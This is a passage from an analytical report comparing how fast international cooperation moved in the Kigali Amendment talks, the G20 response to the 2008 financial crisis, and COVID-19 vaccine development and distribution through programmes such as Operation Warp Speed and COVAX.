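| 15 October 2016 | The parties adopt the Kigali Amendment | about 7.5 |
| 1 January 2019 | The amendment enters into force | nearly 10 |

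The Kigali Amendment took about three times as long to negotiate as the original treaty, counting from the first proposal, even though the institution, the expert panels, the fund and a draft all existed from the start. Only the last stage looks quick, with eleven months between the Dubai decision and the final text. Counting from Dubai would leave out the earlier negotiations, as would counting the IAEA statute from the opening of the New York conference.

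The draft stalled during those years because governments did not yet want it. Among India, China and the Gulf states, some argued that a greenhouse gas belonged under the climate treaties, while others worried about the price of substitutes and whether they would work in very hot countries. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs, but it still took more than three years to get an amendment. To reach agreement, the parties changed the original draft, dividing developing countries into two groups and giving India, the Gulf states and a few others an even later start.

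Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right that the draft saved time at the end. Delegates had been discussing the same legal text for years and could concentrate on dates and money. But no one can tell how long the last stage would have taken without the draft, and no crisis tested whether governments would use a prepared text in a hurry. Adjustments provide better evidence that preparation helps, because the treaty requires a written proposal six months before every decision. For example, UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which the parties received before Copenhagen, set out alternative CFC schedules to choose from.

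The Kigali Amendment made later changes easier. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists HFCs as controlled chemicals, so the parties can now tighten limits on HFCs by adjustment. They have adopted adjustments under the treaty at seven meetings since 1990. They agreed on the most recent ones in Quito in November 2018, and these took effect in June 2019.

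## How did the G20 coordinate within weeks in 2008?

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks in many countries almost stopped lending to one another. Three days later the US Federal Reserve agreed to supply dollars to the central banks of Britain, Canada and Japan. The leaders of the G20 countries held their first summit two months after the bankruptcy. They wanted stricter banking rules and a new division of votes at the IMF, which took years.

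| Date | Event | Time since Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2008 | The Fed extends its dollar lending to three more central banks | 3 days |
| 8 October 2008 | Six central banks cut interest rates together | 23 days |
| 10 October 2008 | Finance ministers of the G7, the seven largest rich democracies, publish a plan to save the banks | 25 days |
| 15 November 2008 | The G20 leaders finish their first summit, in Washington | 2 months |
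| 2 April 2009 | The leaders meet again in London | 6.5 months |
| June 2009 | The Financial Stability Board meets for the first time | 9 months |
| November 2010 | The leaders approve the Basel III banking rules | 26 months |
| January 2016 | The IMF's new voting shares take effect | 88 months |

The G20 leaders met fifteen months after trouble began in money markets in August 2007, so counting from Lehman's failure makes their response look faster.

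### Dollars within days

Before the crisis, many European banks had bought American mortgage debt. When the US housing market collapsed, some of them could no longer renew their dollar loans, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines*. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create euros for these banks, but not dollars. The banks rushed to borrow in the US overnight market each morning, which drove up the interest rate the Fed was trying to hold steady. They also sold American mortgages and other assets, which pushed their prices down further.

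The Fed dealt with this through swap lines, agreements to exchange currencies with other central banks and later reverse the exchange. Suppose the ECB needs $10 billion for ninety days at a time when a euro is worth $1.25:

1. The Fed credits the ECB with $10 billion, and the ECB credits the Fed with €8 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area, which pledge assets as security.
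3. Ninety days later, the commercial banks repay the ECB.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed with interest, and gets its €8 billion back. At 3 per cent a year, the interest is $75 million.

Both exchanges use the same rate, so the Fed loses nothing if the euro falls in the meantime. If a commercial bank fails, the ECB still owes the Fed the dollars. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*, put the risk to the Fed at essentially zero. All three helped manage the crisis as senior officials at the Fed or the US Treasury, so they aren't neutral. But the foreign central banks did repay everything, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

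Central banks had drawn $62 billion by mid-September and $500 billion by the end of October. The total peaked in December at over $580 billion, about a quarter of the Fed's assets. More than half of that went to the ECB.

The Fed could move this fast because it needed no outside approval. Existing law allowed such swaps, and its policy committee could approve them on a conference call. The Fed had used an early version of swap lines since 1962, as Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* explains, and it had opened lines with the ECB and the Swiss central bank in December 2007. After Lehman failed, it mostly had to add more central banks and raise the limits. In mid-October, it removed the limits for the ECB and the British, Japanese and Swiss central banks.

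There was also little to bargain over, since the Fed and the ECB both wanted dollars to reach European banks quickly. The question of blame did come up, and the ECB preferred to present itself as helping the Fed with an American problem. It gave the Fed everything it earned from lending the dollars, which cost it little and didn't delay the loans.

The Fed hesitated more over poorer countries. In October 2008 Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank, asked for a swap line because several large Mexican companies had bet against the dollar and were losing heavily. Fed officials worried that they were taking over the IMF's job and that Congress might object to the risk. They still approved lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea before the end of the month. South Korea drew up to $16 billion and Mexico $3.2 billion, while Brazil and Singapore drew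 nothing.

The joint interest rate cut was even simpler, because each central bank could already set its own rate and they only had to agree on the timing and a statement. On 8 October the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland lowered their rates, most by half a percentage point. By November 2009 most major central banks had cut rates almost to zero, according to the G20's *Progress Report on the Economic and Financial Actions* (2009).

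Two days after the joint cut, the G7 finance ministers published a five-point plan. They promised to keep important banks from failing but left each government to decide how. The United States could act on the plan immediately because Congress had just approved $700 billion for bank rescues. When the House of Representatives voted the rescue down on 29 September, American share prices had their worst day since 1987. The House passed a revised version four days later.

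### Leaders within weeks

The White House announced the Washington summit on 22 October, about three weeks before it began. Governments could organise it so quickly because G20 finance ministers and central bank governors had met regularly since 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Their officials knew each other, and the group already included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which were not in the G7.

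More importantly, the group already had a fixed membership. Choosing twenty members during a panic would have started an argument with the countries left out. Even the existing list caused some trouble. Spain and the Netherlands, which were not members but had larger economies than several that were, attended the Washington summit as part of the French delegation, according to the G20 Research Group.

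The leaders made only non-binding commitments, which saved time but were easy to break. In Washington they pledged not to raise new trade barriers. *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner 2012) reports that seventeen of the twenty members broke this pledge within the first six months of the crisis, with 47 measures between them. The damage was small, with protectionist measures affecting less than 0.8 per cent of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis, although existing trade treaties were probably part of the reason.

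It's also hard to tell how much the summits changed what governments spent. In London the leaders said their spending increases and tax cuts would total $5 trillion by the end of 2010, but these were national measures, and governments had already adopted many of them. The leaders also argued in public over what counted as stimulus, according to Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect*. Drezner cites Germany as an example of pressure from other members. Its finance minister attacked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, and in 2009 it enacted the world's third-largest stimulus. But German exports were collapsing that winter, so the government might have changed its mind anyway.

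### What was in the $1.1 trillion?

The London summit is best known for a promise of $1.1 trillion for the world economy. The leaders' statement, *The Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (G20, 2009), lists $500 billion in new funds for the IMF, $250 billion in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), $250 billion for trade finance and $100 billion in lending by development banks. SDRs are reserves that the IMF creates and distributes among its members. A country can exchange them with other members for dollars or another major currency, and pays interest on those it uses.

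Much of the money had either been offered before the summit or not yet been found. Japan had offered the IMF $100 billion in 2008, and the European Union had offered another $100 billion shortly before the summit, according to VoxEU. Business Standard (2009) reported a further $40 billion from China. No one had yet said exactly where the rest of the IMF's money would come from.

| | Announced | Earlier pledges | New money with a known source | Later commitments |
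|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF | $500 billion | $200 billion | $40 billion | $260 billion |
| SDRs | $250 billion | | $250 billion | |
| Trade finance | $250 billion | | | $250 billion |
| Development bank lending | $100 billion | | | $100 billion |
| Total | $1,100 billion | $200 billion | $290 billion | $610 billion |

By this count, about a quarter of the total was new and had a known source, while more than half was a promise to arrange something later. Even this count is slightly generous, because some of the trade finance and development bank lending came from existing funds. *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (Amandla, 2009), an article from the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, similarly concluded that less than half the package was new or guaranteed. *Reality behind the hype of G20 Summit* (Khor, 2009) reports that Chris Giles, a *Financial Times* journalist, put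 the new commitments below $100 billion, which is only possible if the SDRs don't count as new.

Almost none of the $1tn pledge was money for governments to spend as they liked. *What the $1tn pledge really costs* (Walker, 2009) points out that members would lend to the IMF so that it could lend to others, and that most trade finance consists of loans or insurance against customers who don't pay. If things went well, the real cost would be far below $1tn.

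The pledges look better in the BBC's *G20* (2009), which reviewed them five months later. By September 2009, the IMF had distributed the SDRs and had its $500 billion, after the European Union raised its share to $178 billion. Trade finance was further behind, with $65 billion of the $250 billion in use. Only $2.3 billion of the IMF's new money had gone to borrowers, but the rest may have reassured lenders just by being available, like the swap lines that Brazil and Singapore never used.

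The SDRs came quickly partly because the US Treasury could vote for a $250 billion allocation without asking Congress. A much larger one would have needed congressional approval. The leaders also called for urgent ratification of an IMF amendment that would give SDRs to countries that had joined too late for previous allocations. Governments had approved the amendment in 1997, but it entered into force only in August 2009, after Congress accepted it along with a new American loan to the IMF. A crisis can therefore speed up ratification too, if the legislature receives the text while people are still frightened.

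### From a forum to a board

The G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could discuss risks to the financial system. Few countries outside the G7 belonged to it. In Washington the G20 leaders told it to admit large developing economies, and in London they renamed it the Financial Stability Board (FSB). All G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission became members. The FSB also got a charter, more staff and a wider mandate, including working with the IMF to warn governments of financial risks.

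The FSB first met in June 2009, nine months after Lehman failed, compared with 46 months for the IAEA. That was exceptionally fast, but its founders were mostly changing an existing institution, which already had an office in Basel, a secretariat and ten years of meetings behind it.

The leaders also avoided a treaty, so the new board they announced on 2 April could start work without waiting for ratification. The lack of a treaty made it easier to include central banks and regulators, many of which are independent of their governments and can't sign treaties.

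The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no power to enforce its decisions. Helleiner, in *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance*, notes that its members took on no legal obligations, although Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury Secretary, suggested it could become a "fourth pillar" beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. In November 2011 the FSB named the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and said they should hold extra capital. The list matters because national regulators chose to follow it. They were less consistent about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. The G20 wanted more derivatives trading to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller in case one of them fails. Helleiner finds that many countries introduced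 their rules late and in conflicting forms.

Non-binding cooperation failed on some problems because solving them cost too much. When a bank with branches in thirty countries fails, someone has to pay for the rescue, and governments never agreed on how to share the bill. Many regulators now require foreign banks to set up local subsidiaries with their own capital, so that the regulators don't have to depend on another country's help.

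### Rules within years

Basel III sets out how much capital banks should have, where capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, wrote it but, like the FSB, can't impose its standards. Under the previous rules, a bank with $100 billion in risk-adjusted assets could have as little as $2 billion in ordinary shareholders' capital. Basel III raised this minimum to $4.5 billion, plus a $2.5 billion buffer that the bank can use in bad times. A $3 billion loss would have wiped out the old minimum, but would leave a bank that had the new minimum and the full buffer with $4 billion.

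Drezner calls the two years it took to negotiate Basel III extraordinarily brief, since Basel II took more than six. The Basel Committee managed this despite fierce opposition from banks and after expanding from 13 members to 27 in 2009. But Drezner was writing in 2012, when the work was only partly done. Large banks could still use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and therefore how much capital they needed. In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit this, so that a bank's own estimate could not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. Counting both stages, Basel III took about nine years to negotiate.

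Governments delayed part of this on purpose. Banks that suddenly have to raise their capital ratios may cut lending, which makes a recession worse. In London the leaders therefore agreed to improve bank capital only "once recovery is assured". The delay made economic sense, but it meant governments would negotiate the most expensive rules after the panic had passed, when waiting hurt them less and the banks had recovered some influence.

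The 2010 rules now apply in most large financial centres. The 2017 rules were due in January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of COVID-19. The European Union has applied most of them since January 2025 but has delayed the part on trading until January 2027. Britain has delayed its whole package until the same date. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023, began rewriting it after banks objected, and had no final rule at the start of 2026. Europe and Britain waited partly to see what the US would do, because they didn't want their own banks to face stricter rules than American competitors. If there are no further delays, the last parts will take effect more than eighteen years after Lehman failed.

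Reform of the IMF's voting shares stalled at ratification instead. Votes depended mostly on members' quotas, and by 2008 China's quota was far smaller than the size of its economy justified. In London the leaders asked for a new review of quotas by January 2011. The IMF's members agreed a month early, in December 2010, to move about 6 per cent of quotas to large developing economies and make China the third-largest member.

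The reform needed acceptance by members with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States had about 17 per cent, so the reform could not take effect without approval from Congress, which came only in December 2015. It took effect the following month, 61 months after it was agreed, compared with 17 months for the Bretton Woods charters. Drezner had expected it to take effect by the end of 2012.

The quick loans of 2009 may have made this delay easier. They had already tripled what the IMF could lend, so members could oppose or ignore the reform without leaving the IMF short of money. This fits Drazen and Grilli's argument that softening a crisis can delay reform.

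### Who was left out?

The G20's members produced about 85 per cent of the world's output but made up only a tenth of its countries. South Africa was the only African member until the African Union joined in 2023. Regional groups from Africa and Southeast Asia sent representatives to the London summit, but most poor countries had no seat. Khor argued that the G20 therefore lacked legitimacy and that the United Nations was the better place to decide.

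A UN commission under the economist Joseph Stiglitz published a draft report a week before the London summit, calling for a new global reserve system and an economic council of leaders within the UN. The G20 took up neither idea. A negotiation among all the UN's members would have been more representative, but it could hardly have raised hundreds of billions of dollars in six months. The countries with the money also preferred a smaller group.

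The membership affected who got the money. The IMF allocates SDRs by quota, so by Khor's figures 44 per cent went to the seven richest countries. Low-income countries could expect about $50 billion of the $1.1 trillion total. According to Wolff (2009), most of that $50 billion wasn't new, since donors had already pledged it, mainly at a summit in 2005. They had pledged a share of their national income, which was now falling.

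The Fed, which had no duty to be representative, also chose whom to help. During the crisis it turned down many requests for swap lines, and Helleiner names India, Indonesia and South Africa among the countries it judged unsuitable. South Korea proposed a permanent system open to more countries, but the Fed was wary of the burden. Its crisis lines expired in February 2010. The Fed reopened some of them three months later, when Greece's debt crisis threatened European banks, and in October 2013 it made lines permanent for only five central banks, those of Britain, Canada, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland (New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*).

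Other countries built alternatives. East Asian governments turned their own swap agreements into a shared fund of $120 billion in March 2010 and doubled it two years later. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa created a $100 billion reserve arrangement in 2014. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, had warned colleagues in 2009 that countries without a Fed swap line might restrict foreign banks or build up larger reserves.

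### Did the system work?

Drezner argues that international cooperation helped the world economy recover. Four years after the 1929 crash, world industrial output was a third below its earlier level and trade was down by a quarter. Four years after the start of the Great Recession, output was 10 per cent higher than before and trade 5 per cent higher. The early falls were steeper in the Great Recession, so the stronger recovery wasn't simply the result of a milder shock. But these figures don't prove that cooperation caused it, because governments also did a great deal on their own.

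He doubts that a shared sense of crisis explains the cooperation, since the Great Depression and the oil shocks of the 1970s produced little of it. He points instead to American financial power, existing institutions and broad agreement among economists. Trade provides a partial test of the role of American power. The US share of world imports fell from 18.1 per cent in 2001 to 12.3 per cent a decade later, and cooperation on trade was weaker than on finance. But the round of world trade talks then under way had stalled before Lehman failed, so declining American power can't be the only reason cooperation on trade was weaker.

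Helleiner's 2014 book *The Status Quo Crisis* gives the G20 much less credit. It finds that the dollar remained dominant, the new banking standards remained market-friendly, and the FSB was too weak to be a fourth pillar, although many people had expected the crisis to transform global finance. Helleiner argues that the Fed's swap lines did more than the summits to contain the crisis. His later article finds more change, though much of it was countries protecting themselves through local banking rules and regional funds.

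Drezner and Helleiner disagree more about what to judge than about the facts. Drezner asks whether governments prevented another depression, while Helleiner asks whether they changed the system that had nearly caused one. Drezner himself says that institutions can reinforce existing norms more easily than they can create new ones. The swap lines, the G20 and the FSB were all quick because governments adapted what they already had, which also limited how much would change. *G20 at a Crossroads*, a more recent and critical assessment from the Institute for Policy Studies, also finds that the G20 raised money on a large scale in 2009 and again during COVID-19 but couldn't deliver structural reform.

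Helleiner seems right that the summits mattered little in the first weeks. By the time the leaders met in Washington, the Fed had already lent about $500 billion, and governments had begun rescuing their banks. The summits mattered more for raising money for the IMF and for bringing China and other large developing countries into the rule-making bodies. Agreement on economic policy didn't last long. At the Toronto summit in June 2010, the United States argued for more stimulus, but other governments had grown worried about their debts and turned to spending cuts.

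## How were COVID-19 vaccines authorised within a year?

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine against it on 2 December. Developing the vaccines required much less agreement between governments than Bretton Woods or the Montreal Protocol. Companies and universities did the research, a few rich governments paid for much of it in advance, and each country's regulator made its own decision. Governments did have to cooperate to share the doses, and did so much more slowly.

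| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 16 March | A volunteer in Seattle receives the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 17 April | Britain launches its Vaccine Taskforce | 98 |
| 15 May | The United States announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme | 126 |
| 27 July | Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large final trials | 199 |
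| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first result | 304 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 327 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises the same vaccine | 336 |

*Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett's summary of what Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic found on vaccines, says that discovering, developing and approving a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years. The previous record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine that the United States licensed in 1967. In August 2020, before Britain had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, Russia registered one, but its developers had tested it on only 76 people and hadn't begun the large trial needed to show whether it worked.

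### The years before 2020

Counting from January 2020 understates how long the vaccines took to develop, because much of the science was older. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike, and nearly all the leading vaccines train the immune system to recognise it. Researchers knew to target the spike from studying SARS and MERS, two related viruses that had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002. They also knew that the spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and that its earlier shape makes a better target. By 2017 American scientists working on MERS had found that two small changes to the protein would lock it in that earlier shape. Moderna and BioNTech both used those changes in 2020.

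Their vaccines consist of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Tiny droplets of fat carry the mRNA for the virus's spike protein into cells, which then make the protein. A company can begin designing such a vaccine as soon as it has the virus's genetic sequence, and never has to grow the virus. The first mRNA experiments in animals date from 1990, but the molecule tended to cause inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change could largely prevent this. mRNA was still a gamble in 2020 because, as *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* notes, no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA drug or vaccine for people.

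Oxford University used a different method, in which a harmless virus carries the instructions for the spike. Its researchers were already developing a MERS vaccine this way, and set up a clinical trial three months after receiving the new virus's sequence, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre.

Earlier work also shortened the testing. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that all six companies in the American programme drew on experience with the same technology in other vaccines. One company decided it didn't need separate animal safety studies for COVID-19 because more than ten earlier studies had raised no concerns.

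None of this guaranteed success. CureVac, a German company, also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike, but did not use the chemical change that Karikó and Weissman had found. Its large trial in 2021 showed only 48 per cent efficacy, though new variants of the virus may have partly contributed to that result. The virus was also a fairly easy target, because most people's immune systems clear it without help. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

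### Doing several steps at once

Companies normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and checks mainly for safety. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred people and gives a first idea of whether the vaccine works and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo in thousands of people, or tens of thousands for COVID-19. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before starting the next, partly because each phase costs more than the last and they don't want to pay for a large trial of a vaccine that would fail a smaller one.

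In 2020, vaccine developers overlapped the trial phases. Every company in the American programme that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. At least half of the companies began testing on people before they had completed certain animal studies. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months or so. All six companies still collected safety data from a small group first.

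To save time, one company did not look for the smallest dose that worked, and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. This was a sensible choice in the spring of 2020. But a year later, when most of the world was short of vaccine, a smaller dose might have protected more people.

Regulators saved time by starting to review data before companies had completed their submissions. A company usually submits all its data in one package at the end of its trials. Britain's medicines regulator instead used a rolling review, in which companies sent in data as they produced it. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) told a hearing that, according to the inquiry's expert evidence, this did not make the vaccines or their trials any less safe or effective.

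The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three weeks after the companies applied on 20 November, according to its *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum*. It could decide so quickly partly because it was granting a temporary emergency authorisation, for which it accepted less safety data than for a full licence. For a full licence, the FDA typically expects at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial. When regulators first authorised this vaccine, no data beyond two months were available, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). The FDA granted the full licence in August 2021.

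### A trial that needed people to fall ill

Researchers in the Pfizer-BioNTech phase 3 trial randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to receive two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or salt water. Neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew which injections each person had received. The researchers then counted confirmed COVID-19 cases that began at least seven days after the second injection.

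| | Vaccine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 17,411 | 17,511 |
| Total time under observation | 2,214 person-years | 2,222 person-years |
| COVID-19 cases | 8 | 162 |
| Cases per 1,000 person-years | 3.6 | 72.9 |

Vaccine efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents. Here it was 1 − 3.6/72.9, or 95 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 90 to 98 per cent. The vaccine easily met the FDA's requirements, which were an estimate of at least 50 per cent and a lower limit above 30 per cent.

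A trial like this runs until enough participants have fallen ill. The companies planned their final analysis for 164 cases, and assumed that about 1.3 per cent of unvaccinated participants would catch COVID-19 in a year. The actual rate was about 7.3 per cent, so the placebo group produced 162 cases after about a month and a half of observation per person, instead of the roughly eight and a half months it would have needed at the assumed rate.

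The trial accumulated cases quickly mainly because of where it took place. Of its 152 sites, 130 were in the United States, where infections rose steeply that autumn. By early December, a White House report described the country's surge as its most rapid yet, according to The Day's *FDA review confirms safety, efficacy of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine* (2020). *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the companies had also enlarged the trial from a planned 30,000 people to 44,000, and a larger trial records cases sooner.

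In May 2020, British infections were falling so fast that one of the Oxford vaccine's developers gave its trial only an even chance of producing a result. The team also recruited volunteers in Brazil and South Africa. Several years earlier, the Zika epidemic had faded before researchers could find out whether their vaccines worked. A government that controls an outbreak well may therefore have to wait for trial results from countries where the disease is still spreading.

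High infection rates could shorten the trial only so far, because the FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of safety follow-up. Pfizer and BioNTech had a convincing result on 9 November but didn't apply for authorisation until they met this requirement eleven days later.

A trial of this size can't detect very rare side effects either. The trial had a good chance of detecting a side effect that affected 1 person in 10,000. In early 2021, US monitoring found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses. At that rate, the trial's roughly 43,000 vaccine doses would have produced half a case on average. Hallett concludes that British regulators identified safety concerns quickly once the vaccine was in use, but that Britain's payment scheme for people harmed by vaccines doesn't support them well enough.

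### Paying before knowing

Overlapping trials would have saved much less time if companies had waited for the results before building production lines. Governments therefore paid for much of the manufacturing at risk. Investing at risk means paying for a later step, such as a factory, before knowing whether the earlier step has succeeded.

In an example with invented numbers, a factory costs $500 million, the vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, and building the factory now instead of after the trial would deliver the vaccine six months sooner. The expected saving is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months. The investment breaks even if each month saved is worth $500 million ÷ 1.8, or about $278 million.

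This calculation overstates the cost of building the factory early, because someone would have to build it anyway if the vaccine worked. The extra cost is the 70 per cent chance of wasting the $500 million, or $350 million on average, which lowers the break-even point to about $194 million a month.

It also makes sense to back several vaccines. The next table still uses the simpler calculation, assuming that each vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of success regardless of whether the others fail.

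| Factories built early | Cost | Chance that at least one vaccine works | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | 30% | $278 million |
| 2 | $1 billion | 51% | $327 million |
| 4 | $2 billion | 76% | $439 million |
| 6 | $3 billion | 88% | $567 million |

Each extra factory raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The sixth adds only five percentage points, so it is worth building only if each month saved is worth at least about $1.65 billion. In June 2020 the IMF expected the pandemic to cost the world over $12 trillion in lost output across two years, or about $500 billion a month. If vaccines could recover even 1 per cent of that, about $5 billion a month, all six factories would be well worth building.

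Assuming that the vaccines would fail independently is too optimistic, because almost all of them targeted the spike protein and would have failed together if that had been the wrong target. Operation Warp Speed reduced the risk of vaccines failing together by choosing six that used three technologies. Two of these technologies had not been used in a vaccine licensed in the United States, and the third was well proven.

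A company has less reason than a government to take such a gamble. If a vaccine arrives six months early, the company earns six months of extra sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who don't fall ill and businesses that can reopen. (The same gap could be an argument for governments to fund AI safety work in advance.)

Operation Warp Speed had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. It signed production contracts for the six vaccines between July and November, before the FDA had authorised any of them, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). Pfizer, however, took no American money for development and paid for its own factories. The United States agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of its vaccine, but only if the vaccine was authorised and delivered. Pfizer therefore had a guaranteed buyer but still bore the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work. Its partner BioNTech got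 up to €375 million from Germany for development.

Money couldn't remove every delay. The American programme's goal was 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. Its companies met the date for the first doses but had released only 63.7 million by the end of January. Managers at one factory told GAO they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that usually arrived within one, and skilled staff could be hard to find. The government sent army engineers to oversee construction and asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control.

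### Four ways to organise it

| | Began | Who paid | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | The United States | Backed six vaccines and their production | The government dropped the name in January 2021 |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | Britain | Ordered about 357 million doses of seven vaccines by the end of 2020 | Other government bodies took over its work in 2022 |
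| CEPI | January 2017 | Governments and foundations | Funds vaccines before companies will | Still operating |
| COVAX | April 2020 | Donors, and richer members buying their own doses | Bought vaccines and shared them among countries | Closed at the end of 2023 |

The American and British programmes were national and temporary, and each had one customer. Britain's taskforce recruited people from industry who knew how to judge a vaccine and negotiate with its maker. Its chair, the investor Kate Bingham, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that to have any doses ready on the day of approval, the government had to spend money before it knew which vaccine would work. A committee of ministers made the large spending decisions and officials made the smaller ones, so there were few stages at which a deal could be blocked.

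When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, a promising vaccine had existed for about ten years, but no company had expected enough profit to run the large trials. In response, Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for such work between epidemics. Governments including Germany and Japan added money. CEPI was already funding MERS vaccines when COVID-19 appeared.

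On 23 January 2020, thirteen days after scientists published the virus's genome and a week before the WHO declared an emergency, CEPI announced funding for three COVID-19 vaccines. One was Moderna's. Another was from the University of Queensland, but its developers abandoned it because it could make people test falsely positive for HIV. The FDA never authorised the third. CEPI already had staff, money and a list of developers, so it could fund these vaccines without asking governments to negotiate. But it was much too small to pay for the whole effort. It started in 2017 with $460 million, less than 4 per cent of what Operation Warp Speed committed in 2020.

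### Why did the doses arrive late?

COVAX was a plan for countries to buy vaccines together. CEPI ran it with the WHO and Gavi, an organisation that has bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. Everyone would share the risk that some vaccines failed. Each country would first receive enough for the people most at risk, up to about a fifth of its population.

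As an institution, COVAX was set up very quickly. Its founders announced it less than three months after the WHO declared an emergency, and about 190 economies had joined by the end of the year. It needed no treaty because Gavi was already a legal entity and could sign contracts on its behalf. COVAX began operating about thirteen months after the emergency declaration, when it delivered 600,000 doses to Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. Compared with the IAEA and other ordinary cases, that is close to exceptional.

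COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. It shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses in 2021, more than enough to meet that target, but most of them went elsewhere.

COVAX's money came too late. By the end of 2020 it had raised about $2.4 billion for the 92 poorer economies, or about 60 cents for each of the nearly 4 billion people living there. Operation Warp Speed's $13 billion came to about $39 for every American, although it also paid for research. COVAX's funding improved a great deal in 2021, but by then other buyers had reserved the earliest doses.

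Those buyers were mostly rich governments with their own contracts. By mid-November 2020, buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion doses from thirteen manufacturers, and just over half were for high-income countries with 14 per cent of the world's people. Each government ordered several vaccines in case some failed, as the factory example implies it should. Several then succeeded, and some countries had ordered enough to vaccinate their people a few times over. COVAX was supposed to offer rich countries insurance against choosing a vaccine that failed, but a country with seven contracts already had that insurance and little reason to wait its turn for COVAX doses.

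Then governments limited exports. In its first months, COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the Oxford vaccine under licence. India's epidemic became much worse in March 2021, and the government largely stopped vaccine exports until November. At the end of May, the WHO and its partners expected COVAX to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. The European Union also required exporters to get permission for vaccine shipments, and in March it backed Italy in blocking one to Australia.

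American controls worked less directly. The government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, so suppliers had to serve American vaccine production first. This sped up American vaccines and could make other manufacturers wait. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to allow exports of raw materials.

Rich countries later gave away many of their spare doses, but often at short notice and close to the expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because there wasn't enough time to use them. By then about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one injection, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Some of that gap came from weak health systems and public distrust, which more doses wouldn't have fixed.

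The war-of-attrition model may explain why the crisis helped so much with production and so little with sharing. The pandemic made each month of delay extremely harmful, but in early 2021 it also made being first extremely valuable, because any dose sent to one country was unavailable to others. Governments had little to bargain over while they were funding research and factories, since more production benefited everyone. Once the doses existed, any leader who gave them away early would have had to explain it to voters who were still waiting. COVAX could not force governments to share, a weakness that the WHO Pandemic Agreement is partly meant to address.

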